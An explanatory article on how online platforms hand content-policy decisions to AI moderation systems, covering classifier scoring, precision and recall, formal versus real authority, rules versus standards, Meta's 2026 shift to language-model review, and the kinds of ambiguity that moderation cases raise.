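# How a platform delegates content-policy decisions to an AI moderation system

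## Who makes and who applies a platform's content rules

Content moderation is the work of deciding what content may stay on an online platform and acting on the rest. The operator, the company that runs the platform, sets a content policy, which consists of its rules on what users may post, together with their reasons, definitions and exceptions. A policy team on the operator's staff writes the rules and settles the cases they leave open, but sees very few posts itself. Frontline reviewers make most of the human decisions, applying detailed rules to one post after another. A moderation system works alongside them. It is an AI system that judges posts under the content policy and may act on its own judgement.

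Facebook's vice-president of operations, Ellen Silver (2018), said that the company's content policy team writes the rules, while software and thousands of reviewers enforce them. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, still lists more than 15,000 reviewers and says they cover over 80 languages.

Automated moderation is older than the current interest in AI. The EFF, a digital-rights group, traces it to spam filters, keyword lists and software that recognises copies of known images. In 2017 Facebook publicly described using AI against extremist posts. A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material the company removed had been flagged by AI before any person saw it. The 2020 pandemic reduced the human workforce just as people began to spend more time on social media, so operators relied more on automation, a shift they have not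 reversed.

### From publication to decision

The first checks can run before a post appears. For images, many operators use hash-matching, in which software compares an upload with a list of known illegal images. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, for example, turns a picture grey, divides it into a grid and gives each square a number. This produces a signature that still matches after small alterations to the picture. A new insult under a classmate's photograph matches nothing on any list, so the system has to predict whether it breaks the rules.

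According to Meta (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and separate enforcement software then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people, or sends it to a human reviewer. This separation lets the company change how it handles borderline posts without retraining the model.

The software often classifies bullying with low confidence, because so much depends on how the two people know each other. Meta's *How review teams work* uses bullying as its example of a post that goes to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. The classmate can also report the insult, but a human may not review it, because Meta lets software settle reports about posts it can analyse. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, the company ranks the review queue so that posts about suicide or terrorism, and violating posts that are spreading fast, come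 first, so an insult between two teenagers may wait.

A reviewer who opens a post has few choices. Facebook's manual of the early 2010s gave three: confirm the violation and remove the post, leave it up, or pass it to someone more senior. Passing a case upwards is called escalation. When a moderation system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically, this is called referral. Facebook also gave the same post to several frontline reviewers, and if they disagreed, a more experienced colleague looked again. Above the supervisors and subject specialists were lawyers and policy staff at headquarters. One former supervisor remembered the chain as short, with doubtful posts simply passed up it.

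Users can usually appeal a decision, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes restoring posts that the company removed by mistake. Smaller operators use much the same process. According to Tinder's *Case Reviews*, the dating app's automated systems act on some flagged accounts and people review the rest.

### Policy, guideline and decision

A platform's operator publishes a policy, which is written for users and fairly general. Frontline reviewers work from separate internal guidelines, which are much longer and change more often, though users and journalists tend to speak of the platform's "rules" as one document. A decision is the outcome for a single post.

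Gaps in the public policy and gaps in the internal guidance are fixed differently. Meta says that if the public policy does not cover a harmful kind of post, the company works with outside experts to rewrite the policy. If the policy already bans slurs but the internal list lacks a particular word, staff update the list and retrain reviewers without changing the public text. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a draft from the UK communications regulator that is not yet in force, recommends that large or higher-risk services set and record internal content policies but adds that they "need not publish" them.

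Leaks give some idea of how detailed the internal rules are. In 2012 a worker at oDesk, a contractor that reviewed posts for Facebook, released the manual that its reviewers used. Reviewers had to remove pictures of internal organs or bone but could leave up pictures of crushed heads as long as no insides were showing. A swastika counted as a violation unless the caption or other context suggested that the user was not promoting it. No user could have worked out either rule from a public ban on graphic violence or hate.

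Facebook's reviewers were not supposed to treat earlier decisions as precedent, as a common-law judge does. A past decision reached them only after policy staff had turned it into a rule or a worked example.

### How the guidelines became exacting codes

Early moderators relied heavily on instinct. Charlotte Willner, who reviewed posts at Facebook in 2008, recalled being trained mostly to remove whatever made her feel bad. The written guidance was about a page long and listed things to delete, including Hitler and naked people, without explaining why. At YouTube in mid-2006, a team of ten worked from a single page of bullet points.

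Lawyers would call such guidance a standard, as opposed to a rule. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, while a speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. A standard gives the people who apply it discretion to decide cases that the written rules do not settle, so they can take circumstances into account, but it depends on them having roughly the same idea of what it means. A rule is easy to apply and gives the same result whoever applies it, but it prohibits some conduct that it should allow and allows some that it should prohibit.

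Facebook could rely on a shared understanding while its reviewers were recent graduates in California and its users were mostly American students, but that changed quickly. In 2009 the company opened an office in Dublin and began to outsource review, and in 2010 it added a team in Hyderabad. The volume of content was also growing. YouTube users uploaded 20 hours of video a minute in May 2009 and 48 hours a minute two years later.

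Dave Willner, who rewrote Facebook's guidelines, thought that forty college students told only to delete racist speech would disagree about which posts were racist. His first full draft, in 2009, ran to about 15,000 words and replaced value judgements with things a reviewer could see. He said that anybody could delete photographs of orange hats, but that nobody could reliably delete photographs of ugly clothes. Jud Hoffman, who joined as global policy manager, took the same approach to threats, counting one as credible if it specified any three of four details: time, place, method and target. By this test, a threat to stab a named woman at a fraternity party is credible, but a threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve is not.

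An episode in Hyderabad suggests why the company distrusted looser rules. Reviewers there had a list of observable features that made a picture too sexual, ending with a catch-all instruction to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Hoffman said wrong decisions jumped within a day or two because the team was taking down pictures of people kissing with open mouths.

Willner has since built moderation software. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes frontline guidelines as "black and white codes" and says that reviewers are largely not allowed to use discretion. The paper gives two reasons. First, a platform earns very little on each post, so careful examination is worth the cost for only a tiny fraction of posts, and the policy team can apply its wider sense of what the operator wants only to those. Second, operators train models to predict reviewers' decisions,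 and those decisions make poor training data when reviewers disagree with one another.

Exact codes can also fail, because they may lack an exception that a case needs. In 2016 Facebook removed the Vietnam War photograph of a nine-year-old girl running naked from a napalm attack, and suspended the Norwegian author who had posted it. After a newspaper editor protested on his front page and Norway's prime minister posted the picture too, Facebook's chief operating officer called the removal a mistake and promised to rewrite the rules. Reviewers had probably removed the same picture thousands of times before, when less prominent people posted it. It is hard to blame the reviewers, who were applying a rule about nudity to a picture of a naked child and had no authority to make an exception for famous war photographs.

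### How software judges a post

A trained classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled as violating or not. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those labels. The classifier then gives each new post a score for every category it covers, such as 0.93 for hate speech, and the operator's enforcement software compares each score with preset thresholds. The scores depend on a pattern learned from past decisions, not on the wording of the policy, so when the policy team redefines hate speech, the operator has to collect new labels and train the classifier again. The pattern can also be somewhat arbitrary. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which classifiers of similar accuracy labelled the same post differently because of minor choices during development.

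A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained on a very large body of text to generate text. An operator can give it the written policy and a post and ask whether the post breaks the policy, an approach practitioners call policy-as-prompt. The model gives a verdict and, if asked, a rationale. The policy team can change a rule by editing the written policy. Some language models lack this flexibility because their developers trained them on fixed categories of harm. Adding a category to these models requires retraining, much as it does with a classifier.

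The drawback of using large language models is cost and delay. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which small, fast models check everything and large language models handle the grey areas, such as sarcasm or harassment that depends on cultural context. Chakrabarti and colleagues put the limit for filtering posts before they appear at about 100 milliseconds. Their own small model, CoPE, answers in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, so it may not meet that limit. Even so, Meta (2026) plans to give more of the repetitive review to advanced AI while people keep the most complex decisions.

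### Precision, recall and F1

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these systems because violations are rare. If 200 out of 100,000 posts break the rules, a system that removes nothing would still be right 99.8% of the time.

Now suppose that a system removes 250 posts, 160 of them rightly and 90 wrongly, and misses the other 40 violations. Precision is the share of removals that were correct. Recall is the share of violations that the system caught. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average would:

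- Precision = 160 / 250 = 64%
- Recall = 160 / 200 = 80%
- F1 = 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

Operators can usually trade precision for recall, or the reverse, by changing the score a post must reach before the enforcement software removes it. Raising that score tends to increase precision and reduce recall. F1 weights the two equally, but an operator may well not, because missing a credible threat is a different sort of error from deleting a joke.

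Precision is low in this example mostly because violations are rare. The system wrongly removed only 90 of 99,800 innocent posts, fewer than one in a thousand, but those 90 make up over a third of its removals. If 2,000 of the 100,000 posts were violations and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 95%.

Real violation rates can be as low as the one in the example. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, estimated from what people view, at 0.15% to 0.16%. It also repeats a finding that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. The error rates differ because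 the first is a share of everything users posted, while the second is a share of what the company acted on. Ofcom recommends in its draft that services matching known child abuse images weigh both prevalence and the proportion of false positives when they balance precision against recall.

All these figures depend on someone deciding which posts actually broke the rules. Meta has people label a sample, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties, which is good enough for most posts.

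### The statue post

A forum's operator might ban "praise of violence". A user might then post a picture of a statue of a historical assassin with the caption "we need more like her".

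## What the operator hands over and what it keeps

The forum bans "praise of violence," but the rule doesn't specify whether the caption under the assassin's statue counts. Whoever applies the rule has to decide, and if the forum has put a moderation system in charge, the system makes that decision.

An operator delegates a decision when it lets the moderation system's verdict take effect without a person approving it first, but keeps the power to reverse the verdict and take the task back. A system that only ranks the review queue or suggests verdicts for reviewers to confirm is advisory. Decisions to leave posts up can also be delegated. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rule. Reviewers never see these posts,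 which gives them more time for likely violations.

### Four tasks in running a content policy

Applying a rule means matching a post to wording whose meaning is already clear, such as checking a post for links to a website the forum bans. Interpreting a rule means deciding what it covers when the wording leaves that open, as it does with the statue. Changing a rule means replacing it. In March 2026, for example, Meta announced that it would remove QAnon and Antifa content when it came with "content-level threat signals", a phrase that will itself need interpreting. The remaining task is weighing errors, which means deciding how many innocent posts the operator is willing to lose to catch one more violation.

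Error costs can be turned into a threshold. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules, M the cost of missing a violation and W the cost of a wrongful removal. Removing the post is the better bet when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which is the same as

p > W / (W + M)

If the operator considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation, the system should remove a post only when the probability of a violation is above 0.8. If the operator considers a missed violation four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2. A post with a probability of 0.6 stays up under the first threshold and comes down under the second, even though the written rule is the same.

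In January 2025, Meta changed its view of this trade-off and turned its automated enforcement towards illegal and severe material, a choice no model could have worked out from the text of the rules. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained that scanning automatically for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", EMARKETER reported.

An operator may intend to hand over only the application of its rules. But a language model that receives the ban, the statue post and a request for a verdict has to answer yes or no, and either answer gives the ban a meaning that the policy team never chose. Allowing the model to refer the post instead helps only if it recognises that the ban doesn't settle the case. The operator can also lose control of the balance between wrongful removals and missed violations. If its instructions don't address that balance, it depends on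 how the model's developer trained it.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information.

Their model has a principal, such as a manager, and an agent, such as a subordinate, who have to choose a project. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than picking one blindly. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. A principal who has found out picks her own favourite. If only the agent has, the agent proposes a project and the principal approves it, because she knows too little to improve on it. The agent therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 −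 E) × e, although the principal could have refused every time. Before the cost of investigating, the principal can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the value of her favourite project and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the agent's choice serves her.

Suppose a policy team examines one post in 10,000 and the moderation system gives a verdict on every post. Then E is 0.0001, e is 1, and the system makes the real decision on 99.99% of posts. The team still has formal authority over all of them, since it can rewrite the policy or reverse any verdict. But the team's results depend almost entirely on α, which here is how closely the system's readings match the team's.

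Aghion and Tirole analyse how overload and urgency, among other influences, affect a subordinate's real authority, and a large platform has plenty of both. Their finding about initiative applies less well to a moderation system. They find that giving subordinates more real authority reduces the boss's control but encourages initiative, because people investigate less when they expect the boss to overrule them. Overruling a moderation system does not make it less thorough. The operator instead gives up control in exchange for speed and a lower cost per post.

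### Rules and standards

According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the basic difference between a rule and a standard is when it gets its content. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts. The content of a standard, such as "don't drive too fast", is decided afterwards, when a court determines what it required in a particular case. The two examples also differ in how exact they are, but the paper treats level of detail as a separate question, as does *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012). Even a long policy can therefore work as a standard. The forum could write three pages about praising violence, with definitions and examples, and still leave someone to decide later whether the policy covers praise of historical assassins.

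Kaplow compares rules and standards largely by how much work they take. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work each time somebody applies it, so a rule is usually better when the same sort of case keeps coming up.

Suppose the forum's policy team spends $4,000 worth of time writing an exact rule on historical violence. If a reviewer spends $2.00 worth of time on each such post under the vague wording and $0.10 under the exact rule, the rule pays for itself after about 2,100 posts. If a language model instead costs $0.003 a post under the vague wording and $0.001 under the exact rule, the rule pays for itself only after 2 million posts. These prices are invented, but cheap judgement weakens the financial case for exact rules, and operators may respond by leaving more of the policy for the model to fill in.

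When courts decide what a standard means, they usually publish their reasons, which other people can read and criticise. A moderation system might decide the statue question thousands of times without anyone on the policy team noticing. If it always treats such captions as praise, it effectively bans them as firmly as a written rule would.

### The argument for delegation

Meta's Community Standards are its public content policy. In Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company maintains that these are staying the same and that "the only thing changing is the way we enforce these policies". An argument for this view might go as follows:

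1. Frontline reviewers already apply detailed rules and have little or no discretion.
2. A model applies the written rules at least as well as they do.
3. Cases that need discretion are few, and the system can recognise them and refer them to the policy team.
4. Therefore, replacing reviewers with a model takes no policy choice away from the policy team.

Operators give reviewers little discretion, but reviewers may have to interpret rules even without permission. The reviewers in Hyderabad who took down pictures of open-mouthed kissing were interpreting the word "pornographic", and Facebook would have had less need to show one post to several reviewers if its code had settled every case. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the reviewers had no formal authority over what the rules meant but had some real authority. A Meta employee made a similar point to the *Guardian* in November 2026, calling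 human reviewers "kind of essential for making these nuanced decisions and policy decisions" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

Replacing reviewers therefore moves some interpretation from many people to one model. A thousand reviewers would probably disagree about the statue, and their disagreement might alert a supervisor to the gap in the rules. A single model is likely to treat nearly all such posts alike. This is fairer to users if the policy team would accept the model's reading, but otherwise the mistake is more widespread and harder to notice.

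Technical faults can spread just as widely. Meta reported that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period, though it did not say which system had the bug.

### Meta's deployment

Much of the public evidence on whether models apply rules as well as people comes from Meta. Under the division of work it announced in March 2026, the company's experts write the policies, design and train the AI systems, and measure how well they perform. People also still make complex, high-impact decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. AI takes over work that includes reviewing graphic content and moderating areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics. Meta will also rely less on outside contractors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce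 Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

Before a system makes real decisions, Meta compares its verdicts with those of the company's most experienced reviewers, which seem to serve as the right answers. Meta deploys the system only after seeing it consistently outperform the existing mix of software and ordinary reviewers, even if it does not match the experienced ones. That mix got about one removal in ten wrong, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Staff continue to track the system's accuracy after deployment.

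Meta described several early tests:

- The systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any review team had caught before.
- User reports of accounts impersonating the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- The systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- A system that could detect fake shopping sites reduced views of ads containing scams and other serious violations by 7%.

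These results are useful, but most concern cases that are hard because the facts are hidden. For example, whether an account belongs to a celebrity does not depend on how anyone interprets the policy. Sexual solicitation leaves more room for interpretation, so the result there depends more on whose interpretation counts as correct.

By June 2026, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta expected AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the same article, puts the target at above 90% and dates the replacement to 2025. The half refers only to work that would otherwise have gone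 to people, so it excludes posts that older software was already handling by itself.

The *Financial Times*'s sources thought Meta was mainly trying to save money for its AI investments. Meta denies this and cites quality instead. In its internal tests, language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations.

The practical effect depends on what the 13% measures. Suppose that reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them rightly. If the models make 13% fewer wrongful removals and find 10% more violations, they will remove 87 posts wrongly and 990 rightly, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. If the 13% instead refers to the proportion of removals that are wrong, that proportion will fall from 10% to 8.7%. Because the models remove more posts in total, the number of wrongful removals will then fall only from 100 to about 94. Either way, the models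 do better than the reviewers, but about one in twelve of their removals is still wrong.

The Spanish-language news site Infobae (2026) noted that the accounts it consulted did not describe how Meta ran these tests, which languages they covered, or what the company counted as a mistake.

### What counts as a mistake

Meta's *Precision* (2025), which explains how the company defines mistakes in its regular reports, says that the people who label its samples judge each post "according to our policies". A mistake is therefore a departure from the operator's own reading of its rules. This definition matters little for a banned link but a great deal for the statue post. If the labellers apply "praise" the same way the model does, every removal of such a post counts as correct. If the policy team then tells them that admiring historical figures is allowed, the same removals all count as mistakes,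 although the model has not changed.

Changes in labelling have already shifted Meta's figures. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. It had given much the same explanation a quarter earlier, when the prevalence of nudity and graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram.

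Changing the policy can have a similar effect. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States while the prevalence of most violations stayed largely the same. SMEX (2025), a digital-rights organisation, objected that Meta's new approach had affected how it assessed and reported violations such as hate speech, so the figures probably did not reflect what was happening on its platforms. The objection is a good one for prevalence, because if an operator permits some insults that it used to ban, measured prevalence can stay flat while users see more of those insults.

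Different standards may produce very different results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, posted in the six months before and after Meta relaxed its moderation. It found that violent threats had quadrupled, according to Japan Today's *Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. Both findings could be right, because the nonprofit counted threats against a small group of politicians, while Meta was describing hateful conduct across the whole platform, under its own definition.

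An operator's own reading is still the right standard for judging delegation, because the question is whether the system decides as the policy team would. That standard cannot show whether the policy is good, which was part of the concern Aswad, Carozza and colleagues raised in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. As co-chairs of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, they welcomed much of the March plan, including the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. But they worried about language models "effectively deciding" what speech stays up without human rights necessarily at the centre of those decisions, and urged Meta to publish how its models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

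Checking the system is harder when AI also does the measuring. Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. If the measuring model and the enforcement model misapply a rule in the same way, the posts they both get wrong will not appear as errors.

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses a language model to label samples for this purpose. It says that policy experts review the model's instructions and that people check samples chosen to include edge cases and the model's likely blind spots. It also records the policy version, instructions and model used for each label, so staff should be able to tell whether a rise in violations came from users or from a change in the policy or the model.

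### Employees' accounts and Meta's reply

On 25 November 2026 the *Guardian* published anonymous accounts from Meta employees who said that the move to AI had gone badly. According to Harrison Dupré, they said the systems handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. They also described "skeleton teams", and one employee who tried to contact colleagues about a problem found that their teams no longer existed. Harrison Dupré reports that some teams were left with two-thirds or half of their former staff, while Infobae reports that they were reduced to a half or a third.

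Meta answered that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms and that claims of political bias are baseless. It repeated its figures of 13% and 10% and added that users can appeal.

A lower average error rate doesn't rule out a complaint about particular languages, because mistakes can fall overall while rising in some of them. Suppose that reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 800 in widely spoken languages and 200 in the rest. A model that makes 25% fewer mistakes in the first group and 35% more in the second would make 600 and 270, or 870 in total. That is 13% fewer overall, even though speakers of the smaller languages are worse off. There is no evidence that Meta's results break down like this, but the company could settle the question by publishing them by language and policy area. The employees' accounts are also limited, since they include no error rates, and people who have watched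 their colleagues lose their jobs may well view the replacement unfavorably.

Figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that documents online censorship of sexual health and LGBTQ content, seem to support the employees. It recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae, relying on another site's description of the group's report, puts 514 of them (78%) on Meta's platforms. Some outlets place all 657 there, but Infobae's figure is more plausible because the group's director told RFI (2026) that the cases also involved TikTok and other platforms, although most concerned Instagram. The group counted 210 cases on Meta's platforms in all of 2025, so the fair comparison is with 514, not 657.

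That is still a large increase, but it does not show that AI was the cause. The cases are those one organisation documented, and some of the decisions may have been correct. More people may also have reported problems as the organisation became better known.

Meta's promise that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts is also in some doubt. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI. The promise and the report could both be true if software rejects many appeals before a person sees them, but then users whose appeals it wrongly rejected would never get a human decision.

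### How many cases need discretion

Even if only a tiny share of posts need discretion, there may be too many for a policy team to review. Meta says that people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. If the total were 200 billion and one in a million raised a question the rules didn't answer, the policy team would face 200,000 cases a quarter, or about 2,200 a day. Many would raise the same question, so the team could settle them in groups, but only if somebody had noticed what they had in common.

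The system also has to recognise these cases. Aswad and colleagues warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. If a model misses the sarcasm in a post, it can mistake the post for an ordinary violation and fail to refer it.

Meta's stated criteria for keeping decisions with people only partly deal with this. Complexity is one of them, but Meta's examples are decisions with serious consequences. An appeal over a disabled account matters a lot to its owner but may still be simple, for example if the account plainly belonged to a scammer. The statue post matters little to anyone except the person who posted it, but it raises a policy question that may affect thousands of others. If the operator chooses cases for human review by their consequences alone, the statue post stays with the moderation system.

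### Changing the model

According to heise, Meta used Google's Gemini for moderation before it told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions, which may have made them interpret the policy more similarly. But two models can agree on clear violations and still differ over the statue, just as two reviewers can. An operator that replaces one model with another may therefore change how its policy is applied without editing the text.

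An operator can check for this by running both models on the same posts and sending the policy team the ones they classify differently. Some of the differences will be clear errors by one model. For the rest, the team may find that it had never decided what the rule meant and had left that decision to the old model.

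## What makes a case ambiguous

The forum's staff might call the statue post ambiguous and mean at least five different things. Facts about the post could be missing, the rule could be unclear, or two rules could conflict. Members of the policy team may disagree about what they want to allow, or the model may give inconsistent answers to a question that people find easy. These problems need different remedies, and the policy team can't supply all of them.

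### Five versions of the statue post

Suppose the post is a reply and the moderation system receives only the picture and the caption, "we need more like her". The comment above it might complain that the town has too few statues of women, or call for the prime minister's death. This is an evidence gap, which is uncertainty caused by missing facts about the post or its context. The test is whether more facts would settle the case. Here the thread probably would, so the post should go to a frontline reviewer who can open the thread, or back to the system with the thread attached. Some missing facts are harder to recover. The sentence "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", an example from Kath and colleagues' survey, can be neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice, which no transcript records.

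Now suppose the thread is available and shows that the user admires the assassin for killing a tyrant. The facts are now sufficient, but "praise of violence" still doesn't specify whether it covers killings from centuries ago. This is a policy gap, which occurs when the rules don't address a case, are vague or conflict with each other. If a rule is missing or vague, the test is whether a clearer sentence would settle the case. Here, "This rule includes historical violence" would settle it, so the post should go to the policy team, which should both decide the post and write the sentence. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports promising early results from rewriting ambiguous rules this way and from giving models instructions for interpreting them, similar to the principles courts use to read statutes.

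A case can be ambiguous because two rules conflict. Suppose a forum post celebrates an assassin who is a national hero. One rule forbids celebrating violence, but another lets users celebrate national heroes. Clarifying either rule won't help, because both plainly apply. The forum needs to rank the rules or add an exception to one of them. Someone with authority over both should decide the case, since a violence specialist deciding alone may unknowingly restrict a whole category of patriotic posts.

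When the team meets to rank the rules, it can't agree. One member thinks people should be free to admire those who killed tyrants, while another thinks that admiring any killer encourages imitators. Both have read the same thread and the same rules, so they disagree about values. The operator can test for this kind of disagreement by asking two policy staff separately what the answer should be. If their answers differ, the case should go to someone who can decide on the operator's behalf, such as the head of policy. If a third colleague decided it instead, the verdict would depend on who was on duty.

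The head of policy gives the violence rule priority, and the team writes this into the policy. Everyone on the team would now remove the post, but the model removes it when the policy is in paragraphs and leaves it up when the same policy is in bullet points. The test for this kind of instability is whether the model's answer changes with harmless rewording or with retraining on the same data. This version of the case should go to the engineers who run the model, because the policy team has already clarified the policy.

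The tests can overlap because a vague rule can also make a model's verdict unstable, so a change of verdict doesn't prove that the model is at fault. The operator has to show the post to policy staff as well. If they agree easily while the model's verdict keeps changing, the problem is probably the model. It usually makes sense to look for missing facts before asking the policy team. For example, if the user only wanted more statues of women, the team doesn't have to decide about assassins.

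### Separating doubt from disagreement

An experiment with human raters suggests that measurement can distinguish some of these conditions. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) uses "ambiguity" narrowly, to mean one person's doubt about an item, and "disagreement" to mean differences between people. Raters marked a range of acceptable scores instead of just one. Wide ranges indicate ambiguity, while narrow ranges at different points on the scale indicate disagreement.

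The ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. For disagreement, Chen and Zhang take the share of one rater's range that overlaps another's, subtract the overlap they would expect by chance, which equals the width of the other range, and reverse the sign. With two raters and a scale from 0 to 1, this might give:

- Both raters mark 0.2 to 0.8: ambiguity = 0.6, disagreement = −(1 − 0.6) = −0.4
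- One marks 0.1 to 0.3, the other 0.7 to 0.9: ambiguity = 0.2, disagreement = −(0 − 0.2) = 0.2

The midpoints average 0.5 in both cases, so ordinary average scores would hide the difference.

Chen and Zhang tried this on 50 pairs of words, which people rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which people rated for toxicity. They divided 150 online workers between the two tasks and three conditions. One group saw only the items. Another also saw context, which for the toxicity task was the comment that each item replied to. A third saw no context but got extra guidelines, which other workers had written after discussing their disagreements.

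Among the most ambiguous tenth of the Wikipedia comments, context reduced ambiguity by 25.7%. Among the tenth with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2%. The corresponding reductions for word pairs were 21.4% and 22.2%. Each group had only five of the 50 items, and extreme items tend to look less extreme when measured again. But mismatched remedies, such as guidelines for the most ambiguous items, produced no significant reduction, so remeasurement is unlikely to explain the whole result.

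When every item came with context, average disagreement rose by 3.54% for the comments and 2.06% for the word pairs, although neither rise met the paper's threshold for statistical significance. One plausible reason is that people who know what a comment was replying to can still differ about what counts as toxic. Reading the thread above the statue post could likewise reveal a policy gap that the missing facts had hidden.

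Chen and Zhang then simulated applying remedies to only the most uncertain items, matching each remedy to the item's problem. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly. At most a fifth of the items received a remedy, so the averages were unlikely to change much.

The two scores don't correspond neatly to the five conditions. A rater may mark a wide range because the comment lacks context or because "toxic" is vague. Disagreement may come from an unclear rule, conflicting rules or different values. New guidelines can also create doubt. One of the workers' guidelines, "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic", leaves people to decide what is condescending. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines reduced disagreement but increased ambiguity, perhaps because they gave people more to consider.

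### Disputes between moderators

Disputes on real platforms have equally mixed causes. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 volunteer-moderated Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About 13.5% of the actions belonged to cases where one moderator, human or automated, contradicted another.

Many of these disputes involved no difficult judgement. In one, a keyword filter for racism removed a comment whose writer had joked about being a "europoor", and a person reversed the decision. Bots took part in between 46% and 87% of the disputes, depending on which of the paper's counts is used. When two people disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average, so inexperience may explain some of those disputes. To test for a disagreement about values, an operator should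 therefore ask people who know the policy equally well.

Alipour and colleagues also gave six language models each community's rules and the text of individual comments. The best, a Llama model, had an average F1 across the two possible verdicts of 0.61 on cases people had decided without dispute and about 0.51 on cases where people had disagreed. Half of the test cases were removals, so guessing would score about 0.5. The models weren't the strongest available at the time, and they didn't see the surrounding thread. A moderator who had read the thread might have found some of these cases easy.

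### Equally accurate models that disagree

Instability is easiest to see when models differ only by chance. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model and ran them on four collections of toxic and harmless statements.

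For 34.2% of the statements, at least two of the 35 versions gave opposite verdicts. This share tends to grow as researchers add versions, because one differing verdict is enough to include a statement. The average disagreement between any two versions was 8.3%, which is a more useful figure for an operator replacing one model with another.

About 24% of pairs disagreed on the average contested statement (8.3 divided by 34.2), roughly what a split of five versions against thirty would produce. Gomez and colleagues compare the contested verdicts to a judge flipping a coin, but a coin with those odds would be far from fair. A majority vote should therefore give many of these statements a fairly stable verdict, although others presumably divided the versions almost evenly.

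The versions disagreed more often about statements that had also divided human labellers. But they also disagreed about some statements that every labeller had labelled the same way, which an unclear rule doesn't explain well. The conflicts were also unevenly distributed, affecting about 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements and about 30% of statements attacking women or men.

These classifiers were small by current standards, and the test material was deliberately difficult. The published model was right 83% of the time on the collection it was trained for but only 58% to 68% on the other three, so substantial disagreement was unsurprising. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which is about predicting reoffending, adds that many equally good models can still mostly agree, so worst-case measures may exaggerate the problem.

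### Instability in language models

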